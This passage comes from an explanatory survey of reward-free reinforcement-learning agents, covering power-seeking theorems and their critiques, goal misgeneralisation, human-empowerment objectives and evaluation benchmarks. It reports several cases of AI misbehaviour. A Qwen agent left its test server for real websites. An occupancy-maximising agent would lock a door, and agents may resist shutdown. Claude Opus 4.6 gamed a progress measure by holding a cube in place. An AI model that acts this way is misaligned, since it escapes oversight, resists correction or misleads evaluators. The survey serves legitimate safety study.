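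A test with customer-service tools also gave mixed results. On airline tasks, larger Qwen models had higher empowerment and earned more reward. On retail tasks, where all the models failed more than 90% of the time, the smaller models had higher empowerment. They invented various invalid tool calls and received various error messages, so their actions had recognisable but useless effects.

In another experiment, the agent had to find a username and password before it could use a shop's administration pages. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative value is an estimation error. Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps in empowerment to detect when an agent gains access to something important, without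 listing every kind of access in advance.

One of the method's failures suggests a similar use. On a simulated version of Reddit, a Qwen model did poorly but had a fairly high empowerment estimate. In 40% of its attempts, it left the test server for outside websites, including the real Reddit. That makes the estimate a poor measure of task performance, but someone monitoring the model would want to know that it had left.

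## Which goals reward-free agents come to pursue

Nobody tells a reward-free agent what it should ultimately want, so it might seem that nothing general follows about what it will pursue. A long-standing argument in AI safety concludes that something does. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, and in 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that a few things are useful for almost any goal, so that very different agents should end up seeking them. Applied to agents without a task reward, the argument runs as follows:

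1. Training makes an agent better at raising some quantity, even if nobody wrote a reward.
2. For most such quantities, it helps to stay switched on, to have resources and to keep options open.
3. A capable agent finds out what helps and does it.
4. Capable reward-free agents will therefore tend to seek control over their surroundings.

All three families of methods train an agent to increase some quantity. Contrastive training increases the occupancy of a goal, curiosity training increases novelty or surprise, and empowerment training increases the agent's influence over its future. Whether control helps an agent increase most quantities is partly a mathematical question, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) answered part of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

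### Counting rewards at a junction

Suppose a robot stands at a junction with two doors. One leads to a dock, where the robot switches off for good. The other leads to a workshop with two benches, and the robot can stay at either one. It can't return to the junction. Suppose also that the robot maximises only its long-run average reward, and that we assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the dock and the two benches in every possible order.

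| Dock | Bench 1 | Bench 2 | Best door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Dock |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Dock |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Workshop |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Workshop |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Workshop |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Workshop |

The workshop wins in four of the six cases. With 1,000 benches and 1,001 different rewards, it would win in 1,000 of every 1,001 cases.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version for worlds with finitely many states. Their theorem compares all the rewards that can be made from a given one by swapping its values among the states. Suppose the long-run behaviours available after one choice include a copy of those available after another, meaning that relabelling the states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. If the agent can't reach either set by another route, the larger set is best for at least as many of these rewards as the smaller one. A switched-off agent has only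 one long-run behaviour, so staying on is best for most rewards, counted this way, wherever the agent has at least two other states it can stay in.

They also define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of rewards R:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E over R of [ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

V*_R(s) is the discounted total reward that the best policy earns from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the dock has a power of 1/2 and a bench has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Power is close to the quantity J that Ji and colleagues used to describe how well skills adapt to later tasks.

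An action that leads to more power isn't always best for more reward functions. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a small graph in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is best for only a third of the reward functions. POWER averages how much reward an agent can get, so a position can have a high average because it allows high reward under a minority of reward functions, even if going there is suboptimal under the rest.

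### From perfect agents to trained ones

No real agent follows the best possible policy, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, do not assume one. They treat the whole training process as a function that takes a setting, such as the reward, and produces a trained policy. The process is "retargetable" from outcomes A to outcomes B if a single swap turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. They prove that at least as many settings then favour B as favour A. If n different swaps work and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

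The theorem doesn't apply to a process that always produces a robot that walks into the dock, because that process isn't retargetable. It also doesn't apply to a process too weak to learn the alternative. In Montezuma's Revenge, an early deep-learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, so rewards placed elsewhere can't affect what it learns. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can choose between a key in the first room and a sword outside it. If it stays for the key, swapping the values of the key and the sword will make it leave for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be easier to retarget, because people value algorithms that can learn whatever task they're given.

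Exploration without rewards adds to this ability. Burda and colleagues' curious agents got well beyond the first room without receiving the game's score. A goal-conditioned policy goes further, since people can change its goal after training. If the dock, where the robot switches itself off, is one of 1,001 possible goals, a competent policy will keep the robot on for the other 1,000. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a person chooses the goal and can have the robot switch itself off by choosing the dock.

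### Objections to the count

The same observation lies behind the main objection to the theorems, which Thorstad (2024) calls "designer neutrality" in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The theorems give equal weight to every way of rearranging a reward's values, but designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. We want to know what is likely given the choices people will make, and the theorems show at most that people need to use some judgment. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorems don't establish it.

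In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad illustrates the point with an everyday example. A person might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The person could have had these two values swapped, but it doesn't follow that they could *easily* have been swapped. Listing more crimes adds more swaps that favour crime, but doesn't make the person any more likely to be a criminal.

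Thorstad also offers a counterexample called Dreamland, which replaces the dock with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep in different ways, that the agent can never leave. With 1,000 such states against two benches, counting states predicts that 99.8% of rewards will send the robot to Dreamland. If that is right, dangerous agents are easy to make harmless. If a sensible agent would instead treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is also a poor guide to shutdown. The second answer seems correct for most goals that people would give a robot, and it considerably weakens the counting argument.

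Another of Thorstad's objections is that money would help most people with their goals, but few would rob a bank for it because they also care about other things. This objection is weaker for a contrastive agent, whose objective contains only the occupancy of one goal at a time. Any restraint has to come from the goal itself or from what the agent is able to learn.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes only that the distribution of goals favours no outcome in advance, rules out no kind of preference and excludes complete indifference. Under these assumptions, if one position offers every probability distribution over outcomes that another offers, plus some more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position's options extend beyond the second's in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose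 it. Survival usually offers the wider range of options, because a living agent can do nothing and get roughly the outcome it would get if it were dead.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict them all. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise any single outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that dislikes one outcome and likes the rest is certain to be satisfied in the first position and has a 0.92 chance in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has a 0.11 chance of getting it in the first position and a 0.25 chance in the second. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on how easily the agent is satisfied.

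We know more about goal-reaching agents than the theorems assume. Their goal is a single state, and they are indifferent to the rest, so they should prefer whatever makes that state more likely. Tarsney adds that the argument predicts more about agents with a chance of near-absolute power, which is attractive for almost any goal, than about agents in a crowded world, where seeking power has drawbacks. Neither situation applies to a simulated ant in a maze.

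Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, calls the assumed distribution the "known weak point" of the power-seeking theorems and avoids it by defining power with occupancy measures. State A is at least as powerful as state B if the agent can produce from A every occupancy measure it can produce from B. This definition resembles Tarsney's inclusion test and, like it, can't rank some pairs of states. For example, a wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can travel each have options that the other lacks.

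### Control as a means and as the objective

The theorems concern agents that seek control as a means to something else, whereas empowerment training makes control itself the objective. At the junction, an empowerment-seeking robot goes to the workshop, where its empowerment would be 1 bit, rather than to the dock, where it would be 0 bits. There is no reward to swap, so the dispute over how to count rewards doesn't affect this prediction.

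This robot can choose among a thousand distinguishable states in Dreamland, which gives it about 10 bits of empowerment, so it would leave the workshop to count sheep. Thorstad's absurd consequence fairly describes what an empowerment-seeking agent does when nobody has restricted which variables count toward empowerment.

An agent that seeks control as a means to a goal can have enough of it. Once a goal-reaching robot has a reliable route, another route doesn't help it. An empowerment-seeking agent always gains from another option, though less each time. Going from one option to two adds 1 bit, and going from 1,000 to 1,001 adds 0.0014 bits. Other agents' actions make its future harder to control, so it may also have a direct reason to restrain them, as the stronger pendulum did in Shah and colleagues' simulations.

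Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, warn that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Empowerment training deliberately gives the agent a useful means to pursue as an end.

Ji and colleagues' agents fought off enemies and built shelters, but their training rewarded control, so they don't show that agents with other objectives learn to seek it. The curious agents that avoided dying are better evidence, since their objective was novelty and survival was only a means to it. However, they avoided death because it sent them back to a familiar starting point, and they might have learned to die often in a game that restarted somewhere new.

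### The training objective and its proxies

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) challenged the assumption made so far that an agent pursues the quantity its training raises. The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If such an agent were rewarded for eating pizza, it would rather get the reward without the pizza than the pizza without the reward. Turner argued that reward mainly changes a network's weights during training, and that the trained network need not pursue reward at all.

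In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without planning in a model of the world. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target?* describes a disagreement with the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The two positions partly concern different systems. A program that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward is much closer to having reward as its goal than a network that repeats whatever earned reward in the past.

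Another essay, *Two notions of a goal*, separates target states from success metrics. An agent acts to bring about a target state, while training uses a success metric to adjust the agent. After learning ends, the agent keeps acting but is no longer adjusted. For a contrastive agent, the target state is the goal it receives, and the success metric is the critic's estimate of occupancy. The actor learns to raise this estimate, so the agent can fail if the critic is wrong about which actions lead to the goal or if the actor doesn't choose the actions the critic rates highly.

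Wang and colleagues' shallow agents relied on straight-line distance, and Bastankhah and colleagues' agent made detours to a mislabelled patch of floor. In both cases, the agents followed a proxy goal, which usually coincides with the intended goal but can differ from it.

In 2022 two groups published the best-known demonstrations of this problem, which they called "goal misgeneralisation". Both groups trained their agents with rewards. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys too, and when the researchers moved it to a world full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Rohin Shah and colleagues trained an agent to harvest trees in a world with plenty of them. It learned to chop as fast as it could, and in new surroundings it destroyed the forest. Both agents could still find keys or fell trees, but they pursued the wrong goal.

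Thorstad argues that such mistakes become rarer as training covers more situations, and notes that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. But a model that can explain a mistake may still make it. In later grid tests by Arghal and colleagues, the language model sometimes fetched useless keys too, though it wasn't nearly as bad as the chest-opening agent.

Practising many goals should protect a reward-free agent from some proxies. In the three-cell corridor, an agent that always receives C as its goal can learn "go right" and look perfectly goal-directed, but this rule fails if the agent also practises reaching A. Practice doesn't remove a proxy that works for every goal in training. If all the practice takes place on open ground, "reduce the straight-line distance" works for every target, so training doesn't push the agent to learn anything else until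 a wall blocks the direct path.

One could test whether contrastive agents learn to pursue a proxy by training them with a landmark that always accompanies the goal, then separating the two. If the agent went to the landmark, that would be clear evidence that it was pursuing the landmark as a proxy. Failing to reach the goal would not be enough evidence, since the agent might just be lost.

### What a goal state leaves open

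Even an agent that pursues exactly the goal it receives may not do what the person who set it wanted. A goal state describes one moment and does not specify which features of that moment matter, what should happen afterwards or how the agent may get there.

A goal that specifies only a robot's position leaves out its posture, as the falling humanoids showed, while a goal that is a complete observation includes details that nobody cares about. Suppose a block is red in some episodes and blue in others, and never changes colour within an episode. Colour then helps a contrastive critic recognise true future states, because the block always has the same colour in them as in the present state. If a person gives the agent a picture of a blue block in the bin as its goal, but the block on the table is red, an ideal critic would give the goal a probability of 0 after every action, so its scores wouldn't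 favour any action. A real network will still give some scores, but its training doesn't determine whether they will depend on the block's location or its colour.

An agent's discounted occupancy increases the longer it stays at its goal. With γ = 0.99, arriving and staying gives 100 times the occupancy of touching the goal for one step. The agent therefore also has a reason to protect what it has done. Suppose the goal is a cup on a table, and after each step there is a 1% chance that somebody takes the cup away for good. If the agent puts the cup down at once, its occupancy is about 0.50. If it first spends ten steps locking the door so that nobody can come in, its occupancy is about 0.90, so an agent that maximised occupancy would lock the door.

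This is the same argument for control, but without the assumption about random rewards. It requires only a goal that lasts, a person who might undo it and an agent that has learned what locks do. The robots in the contrastive experiments met only some of these conditions, because their goals lasted but no simulated person came to remove the puck. An objective that counted only the first arrival at the goal would remove the incentive to guard the cup, although Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues found that agents trained this way crash into their targets.

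When a goal specifies only a final state, two routes to that state are equally good apart from the time they take. Wang and colleagues' humanoid could vault the wall because its goal didn't rule this out, and Liu and colleagues' arm could either carry a block to a bin or flick it in. Some side effects do show up in the final state, so a goal given as a full picture of the room can include an unbroken vase. But the picture doesn't show how fast the robot moved, how much noise it made or whether it asked first, so a designer who cares about these has to add some record of the past to the state.

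Turner and colleagues suggest that, across many possible rewards, optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase straight away, because breaking it permanently removes options. A robot with only one goal may have no use for those options, so it may break a vase that blocks its shortest path.

### Empowering people instead of the agent

If control is useful for most goals, perhaps an assistant should increase the control of the person it works for, which it could do without knowing what the person wants. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tried this with language models that suggest code. Programmers often complain that such assistants start well but then guess wrong and write a long block of code that the programmer has to repair.

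Their method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable part and stop before the next real decision. It uses programs that people have already written and needs no ratings:

1. Choose a random point in a program.
2. Ask a language model how likely it finds the text that the person wrote next.
3. Take the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest exactly that stretch.

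Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.3. The running product is 0.90, 0.86, 0.68 and then 0.21, so the assistant learns to suggest three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. The first three are predictable, so the programmer's choice of them carries little information about the finished program, while the choice of the fourth carries much more.

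In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred the Empower assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. It also made 38% fewer suggestions. In simulations with another language model as the programmer, Empower raised the success rate on hard problems by 192% on average, compared with assistants trained by ordinary fine-tuning on human text.

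These are good results for a training signal that needs so few resources, but the method measures predictability, which approximates empowerment only under certain assumptions. Predictable text can still contain an important decision. For instance, an assistant may fill in the usual security settings when the programmer meant to use different ones. The study also measured help within a task, so it provides little evidence about how much control people keep over months of use.

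Oberman's model concerns this longer period. A share of a person's behaviour follows an advisor's suggestions, and each message can increase that share:

next reliance = (1 − decay) × reliance + cultivation × (1 − reliance)

With a decay of 0.05 and a cultivation of 0.1, reliance grows from 0 to 0.1, then 0.185, and levels off at two-thirds. Oberman measures the person's power by what they can still guarantee whatever the advisor says, and proves that this power never rises as reliance grows, provided that the advisor can recommend anything the person could do. In one worked example, an advisor that maximises approval cultivates reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen. The result doesn't count directly against Ellis and colleagues, because this advisor seeks approval and not the person's empowerment, but it shows that an assistant can leave every choice formally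 open while the person loses control.

A second difficulty is that empowering one person can disempower another. Suppose Ann and Ben can each choose among four rooms, which gives them 2 bits each. A robot could move a cupboard so that Ann can reach 16 rooms and Ben is stuck in one. An assistant that maximised Ann's empowerment would move the cupboard, because she gains 2 bits and Ben's loss isn't part of its objective. Shah and colleagues' simulated flock, in which the followers fell into line to empower their leader, is a similar case.

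Adding up everyone's bits doesn't help Ben, since the total is 4 in both cases. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a total that gives most weight to the people with least power. They begin with a set of goals that a person might have, and estimate the discounted probability C that the person would achieve each one. A person's power is then

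I = log₂ of the sum of C² over all possible goals

Four goals that the person can certainly achieve give 2 bits. Four more that the person achieves half the time add only as much as one certain goal, bringing the total to 2.32 bits. Heitzig and Potham prefer this measure to Klyubin and colleagues' empowerment because it is about achieving goals, and because C can allow for people's habits and mistakes. For example, a door that someone wrongly believes is locked adds nothing to their power.

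To combine people, they use

P = −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξ × I) over all people

where ξ sets how strongly the total penalises inequality. With ξ = 1, the original rooms give P = 1, and moving the cupboard lowers it to about −0.09. Even unlimited power for Ann couldn't make up for Ben's loss, because Ben's term alone keeps P at or below 0. A further formula combines P over time and is averse to risk, so that the robot doesn't gamble with people's power.

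Heitzig and Potham derive much of this from explicit requirements. One is that shifting power from a stronger to a weaker person should count as an improvement. Using simple model situations, they argue that a robot with this objective would follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. But somebody has to supply a list of possible goals, a model of how people behave and several parameters, and a mistake in any of them changes whom the robot helps. If the list contains thousands of goals that nobody has, the robot may protect those at the expense of the few that people care about.

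The objective also leaves the robot with an interest in its own control. Heitzig and Potham expect it to protect itself from harm, since a broken robot can't empower anyone. They also expect it to accept correction, and these two behaviours conflict when a person wants to switch it off. How the robot should act then depends on its estimate of what people could achieve without it.

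## Evaluating an agent when there is no reward to report

We can judge a chess program by how often it wins. For an agent trained without a task reward, researchers have to choose a measure themselves, and their choice can change which agent looks best. Zero-shot performance, in the last row of the table, is how well an agent does on a new goal without further training.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses | How it can rise without better behaviour |
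|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | The agent can touch its goal | What happens afterwards | Racing through the goal |
| Goal occupancy | The agent arrives early and stays | Which goals it never reaches | Falling over inside the goal region |
| State coverage | The agent has been to many places | Whether it can go back to them | Counting variables that random movement changes |
| The agent's own objective | Training is working | Whether the behaviour is useful | Exploiting errors in the estimate |
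| Achievement count | The agent can do many things on a list | Everything not on the list | Collecting the easy items |
| Speed of adaptation | Earlier training helps with a later reward | Which part of it helped | Choosing tasks close to what the agent practised |
| Zero-shot performance | The agent can use what it learned at once | Agents that take no goal as input | Testing on goals close to the practised ones |

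### Touching the goal and staying there

Success rate and goal occupancy can give opposite impressions of the same agent. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues measured both for agents that had 32-layer networks and an objective that counted only the time taken to reach the goal.

| Task | Success rate | Steps at the goal, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, U4 maze | 100% | Over 800 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 100% | Close to 0 |
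| Arm, easy push | About 90% | Close to 0 |

The humanoid does as well as the ant on success rate, but that measure leaves out what happens after they reach the goal. Both arrive too fast, and the ant can turn round and come back, while the humanoid falls.

One could instead count a success only if the agent stays for a few steps, but the right number of steps depends on the robot. Once a robot arm's cube has stopped, it tends to stay where it is, but a humanoid has to keep balancing. In Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues' tests with 16-layer agents, training the arm to keep its cube in place for 4 steps lowered the peak probability of being outside the goal region after arrival to about 0.30. That probability was still near 1 for humanoids trained to stay for 8 steps, and about 0.75 for those trained to stay for 16.

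Goal occupancy has a different weakness, which is that it combines several aspects of performance in one average. An agent that reaches every goal after 550 of 1,000 steps and stays there scores 450. So does an agent that reaches half its goals after 100 steps, stays there, and never reaches the others. To tell these agents apart, one needs the share of goals reached, the time taken to reach them, and the share of the remaining steps spent there.

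### Coverage and the agent's own objective

A coverage count depends on which variables the researchers include and how large they make the cells. Mohamed and colleagues counted horizontal positions for the ant but included height for the humanoid, so a humanoid could raise its count by jumping on the spot. An agent pacing around one square metre covers 1 cell if the cells are a metre wide, and up to 100 if they are 10 centimetres wide. A count over all of training also includes places the agent reached once by accident and could never reach again.

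Measures that need no map have similar problems. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, recorded 2.1 billion steps from up to seven agents in each of three Atari games and Minecraft. They shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, then used these images to calculate how varied the images were, how much information each agent had gained about its world, and how strongly its actions affected the next image (a form of effective empowerment).

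In Minecraft, the random agent saw the most varied images. Their entropy was 16.2 nats, compared with 14.8 for an agent trained only on random network distillation. An agent can easily see something new by swinging the camera about. In Breakout, the random agent had the highest empowerment, because nearly every action moves the paddle.

Across all the games, the three measures had correlations of 0.41 to 0.54 with task reward and 0.66 to 0.89 with human similarity, which is the overlap between the images an agent saw and those human players saw. One agent never acted and scored near 0 on almost everything, and including it can change the correlations considerably. In Breakout, the correlation between empowerment and reward is 0.48 with this agent and about −0.32 without it, recalculated from the published values. The positive correlation in that game therefore depends entirely on the inactive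 agent, although six agents are too few to show that the relationship is really negative.

A rise in the agent's own objective is even weaker evidence, because training is designed to increase it, so a rise shows only that the optimiser works. The language models that rewarded themselves by majority vote kept receiving more reward while their accuracy fell, and one empowerment-seeking ant had higher empowerment estimates but covered less ground. For a curiosity reward, even the direction of change is ambiguous, since the reward may fall because the agent has learned a great deal or because it is stuck somewhere familiar.

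It helps to measure every agent with the same separate estimator, using variables chosen in advance. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) did this in the survival game Crafter, defining a state by what the player was facing, what it was carrying and whether its health or supplies had just improved. One agent had trained to maximise entropy in a representation it learned itself. By the common measure, it had lower entropy than the two other trained agents, neither of which had trained to maximise entropy directly.

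### How a task reward gets back in

Achievement counts in games like Crafter depend on a list that a designer wrote and that can also serve as a reward, although they seem compatible with reward-free training because the agent never sees them. Lidayan and colleagues used the list as a reward for a comparison agent, which earned 1 point the first time it unlocked each achievement in an episode, with small adjustments for health.

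Such a list of achievements can serve as a final test, but it causes problems when researchers also use it to choose settings or checkpoints. To compare their curiosity method with the temporal-distance method, Mohamed and colleagues tried several configurations of their own method and kept the one with the best overall performance, but used the published settings for the other. Choosing this way gives a method an advantage even if none of its configurations is really better. If ten configurations are equally good and their measured scores vary by a standard deviation of 1 achievement, the best of the ten will look about 1.5 achievements better than it is, on average. Running the chosen configuration again with new seeds removes this bias, but the achievements have still served as a task reward.

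An average count can also hide large differences. An agent that always unlocks the same 8 achievements and one that unlocks 16 half the time both average 8. The success rate for each achievement would show this difference and whether the agent had mastered anything difficult. The best reward-free result covered earlier, 7 to 8 of 22 achievements in Craftax-Classic, is hard to interpret without those rates.

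### Adapting to a reward that comes later

In *URLB*, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) proposed judging reward-free training by how well it prepares an agent for a task. In their benchmark, an agent first practises for up to 2 million steps without a task reward. It then receives a task reward and has 100,000 steps to adapt. The benchmark has 12 tasks for three simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and an arm. An agent scores 100% if it matches one that trained on the task reward for 2 million steps.

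The best methods reached 40 to 70%. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer practice didn't help or made the agent worse. When the robots received coordinates instead of images, agents with no practice did about as well as most of the others. Laskin and colleagues also tried a range of settings for each method and kept the best, so these results include some selection by task reward.

A year later, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues nearly solved the version with images (*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, 2022). Their agent learned a world model, a network that predicts what will follow each action, and scored 93.6%. A similar agent without any practice scored 28.2%.

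How the researchers reused the networks after practice matters more here than the score. They kept the world model but discarded the critic, because the critic's values described the old intrinsic reward. A critic that has learned to give high values to unfamiliar states is of little use when the task is to stand still. They kept the actor for the two walking robots, whose task rewards gave frequent feedback. For the arm, they discarded the actor too, because its tendency to move far from the starting position could make it miss the target.

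A high score on this benchmark doesn't show that the agent behaved sensibly before the reward arrived, because most of the benefit may come from the data it collected. Random movement was among the better ways to collect data for the arm, so a fair test should include both an agent that practised at random and one that didn't practise. Whoever decides which networks to keep also needs to know what kind of reward is coming.

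### Benchmarks for new goals

Laskin and colleagues left out zero-shot tests because they apply only to goal-conditioned agents. For those agents, the main question is how far the test goals are from the goals they trained on.

JaxGCRL, the benchmark of Bortkiewicz and colleagues, draws its goals from ranges or lists that people wrote. In the task with a two-legged "cheetah", the goal is always in one of two places, one on each side of the start, so an agent that had only learned to run left and run right could pass. The benchmark tests control and route-finding better than it tests new goals. By 2026 the best agents reached nearly every goal in its standard ant mazes, while the hard pushing task and the humanoid mazes remained difficult. Researchers have started to enlarge the mazes to keep telling good methods apart.

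OGBench, released in 2024, does not test exploration. Agents learn from fixed recordings and then try to reach set goals in simulated mazes, robot-arm tasks and other simulated worlds. A good result shows that an agent can make use of data, but not whether it could have collected the data itself.

*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer et al., 2025) is a harder test of new goals. A simulated robot has to build structures from cubes. Under the reward-free protocol, it doesn't see the target structures during training and receives the cubes' target positions only afterwards. An agent could hardly practise every structure in advance, so it has to learn skills it can recombine.

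Some of the structures also require an insight, such as a T made of two cubes side by side on top of a single cube. Each cube is 4 centimetres wide, so the centres of the upper cubes lie 2 centimetres from the middle, directly above the edges of the lower cube, and the upper cubes topple. If the robot first turns the lower cube by 45 degrees, its corners reach 2.8 centimetres from the middle and the T stands.

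Ghugare and colleagues tested reward-free methods on 12 of the simplest structures. The best method built both one-cube structures, made some progress with two cubes and achieved almost nothing with three. Agents trained from scratch with a dense reward also failed on the harder structures with up to four cubes. These results apply only to the methods tested, and Park and colleagues' contrastive agent has since built towers of eight cubes. However, BuilderBench counts a tall tower as easy because building one repeats a single skill.

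Language models did much better on the easy structures when they received the target, a text description of the scene, and ready-made commands for picking up and placing cubes. Agents that could reflect on earlier attempts averaged over 90%. But the best agent solved at most two of the 27 hard structures. The models were GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each run once per task, and stronger models have appeared since.

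In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly put a cube on the unstable T, and it fell each time. It then held one upper cube in the gripper and concluded that two cubes out of three was the best possible result. That counts as 67% progress when measured by the share of cubes in the right place, although the structure doesn't stand by itself. The designers anticipated this trick in another structure, where they added a target for an extra cube so that the robot couldn't hold a different one in place.

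### People and agents in the same game

Another option is to compare agents with people who have been given no goal. Lidayan and colleagues let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 and over play a simplified Crafter for up to 20 minutes. A video explained the buttons but gave no aim, and the screen showed no score. The agents trained for a million steps with a novelty reward, an entropy reward or the achievement reward, using 13 seeds for each.

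Adults explored better than either intrinsically motivated agent on all five measures, which covered achievements and the share of the map visited. The agent trained on achievements matched the adults in the average number it unlocked per episode. Agents needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar levels. (At about five steps a second, 20 minutes of play is some 6,000 steps.)

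The people in this comparison started with knowledge that helps in Crafter. About 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft, which Crafter imitates, and almost anyone would guess that a pickaxe is for stone. The gap in speed therefore reflects both what people already knew and how they explored, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Lidayan and colleagues also asked which intrinsic objectives correlated with good play. People who unlocked more achievements tended to have higher entropy and empowerment, but not higher information gain. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. The researchers suggest that agents should seek variety first and control later.

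The evidence for empowerment is weaker than it looks because some of the correlation is built into the measure. The study added up the empowerment of every state a player had experienced and treated untried actions as having no predictable effect, so the total tends to grow with play. The total also rises when a player finds actions that change the inventory, and many achievements require such actions. The results also differ from those of Matusch and colleagues, who found that information gain was closely related to human similarity. The two studies used different definitions of states and information gain, and different measures of success.

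Among ten children who talked to themselves while playing, those who more often stated a goal, such as needing meat, unlocked more achievements per episode (a correlation of 0.8). Talking about goals may help children play better, or better players may have more goals to talk about. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and adults showed no such pattern.

### Testing which goal the agent has

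All the measures so far show how well an agent performs, but an agent can perform well for the wrong reason. To find out what goal it pursues, an evaluator has to change the situation so that different explanations of its success predict different behaviour.

Suppose a maze has four arms, one in each compass direction, and an outer corridor joins their ends. The agent starts in the middle and receives the coordinates of its goal. Early in training it explored the whole maze, but since then its goal has nearly always been at the end of the east arm, next to a lamp. It now walks there every time. There are at least three explanations:

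- It has the intended goal, which is to reach the coordinates it receives.
- It has a proxy goal, which is to reach the lamp.
- It has a habit of walking east.

| Change | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the goal to the north arm | North | East | East |
| Move the lamp to the south arm | East | South | East |
| Move the goal north and the lamp south | North | South | East |
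| Block the east arm | Takes the outer corridor | Takes the outer corridor | Stops at the barrier |
| Push the agent into the south arm on its way | Finds another way east | Finds another way east | Walks east into a side wall |
| Replace the agent's internal code for "east" with its code for "north" | North | East | East |

Moving both the goal and the lamp to different new arms can show whether the agent pursues the intended goal, follows the lamp or goes to its usual arm out of habit. Moving only one of them would leave habit indistinguishable from following the one that stayed put. Suppose that, allowing for mistakes, each explanation predicts that the agent will choose the expected arm 85% of the time and each other arm 5% of the time. If the lamp is in the south arm and the goal is in the north arm, and the agent goes south in four of five attempts and north in the other, that result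 is about 4,900 times as probable if it follows the lamp as if it pursues the goal. This result would apply only to the network tested. A network trained with another seed might have learned something else, so the test should be repeated across several seeds.

To check whether the agent is lost, one can put the goal and the lamp together in the north arm. If the agent wanders, it is probably lost. If it walks east again, a habit is more likely.

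The results of blocking the path are harder to interpret. An agent can pursue the right goal and still walk into a barrier because it relies on straight-line distance, as the shallow ants did. If training continues after the change, the agent may learn the way round, but the test then measures the learning process more than the original policy.

Pushing the agent off course tests whether it responds to where it is. Liu and colleagues' arm passed a mild version of this test. Passing rules out a fixed sequence of movements, but not a habit of the form "in this place, do that", which can also cope with small disturbances.

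Editing the agent's internal representations comes closest to testing whether a represented goal steers it. Bastankhah and colleagues ran a similar test with a mislabelled patch of floor. Interpreting an edit requires a comparison edit with a random vector of the same length, since any large disturbance might change the agent's route. A failed edit is only weak evidence that the agent has no represented goal, because the edit may have changed too few layers, as Arghal and colleagues' single-layer edits did.

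A curious agent has no target that the tester can move, so the tester has to change what is new to it. The tester could let the agent explore the north arm until it loses interest, then put unfamiliar objects there and let training continue. An agent that seeks novelty should return much sooner than one that has learned to avoid the north arm. To test whether an agent seeks empowerment, the tester could disconnect the levers in its favourite room. An agent that seeks control should leave once it has learned that the levers no longer work.

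Maximum-entropy goal-directedness could turn the results of such tests into a score, but somebody would still have to think to include the lamp among the candidate goals.

### What to report about a reward-free agent

A reader can't judge these agents from a learning curve and a few videos. A useful report would state the following:

- **What trained the agent.** The signal that updated each network, and whether it used a distance to the goal, a progress score or any other quantity that somebody designed for the task.
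- **What people specified.** All the design decisions listed earlier for goal-conditioned learning, from the goals to the simulator, as well as any built-in movements. For curiosity and empowerment, this also includes the noise, the time horizon and the variables the agent should explore or control.
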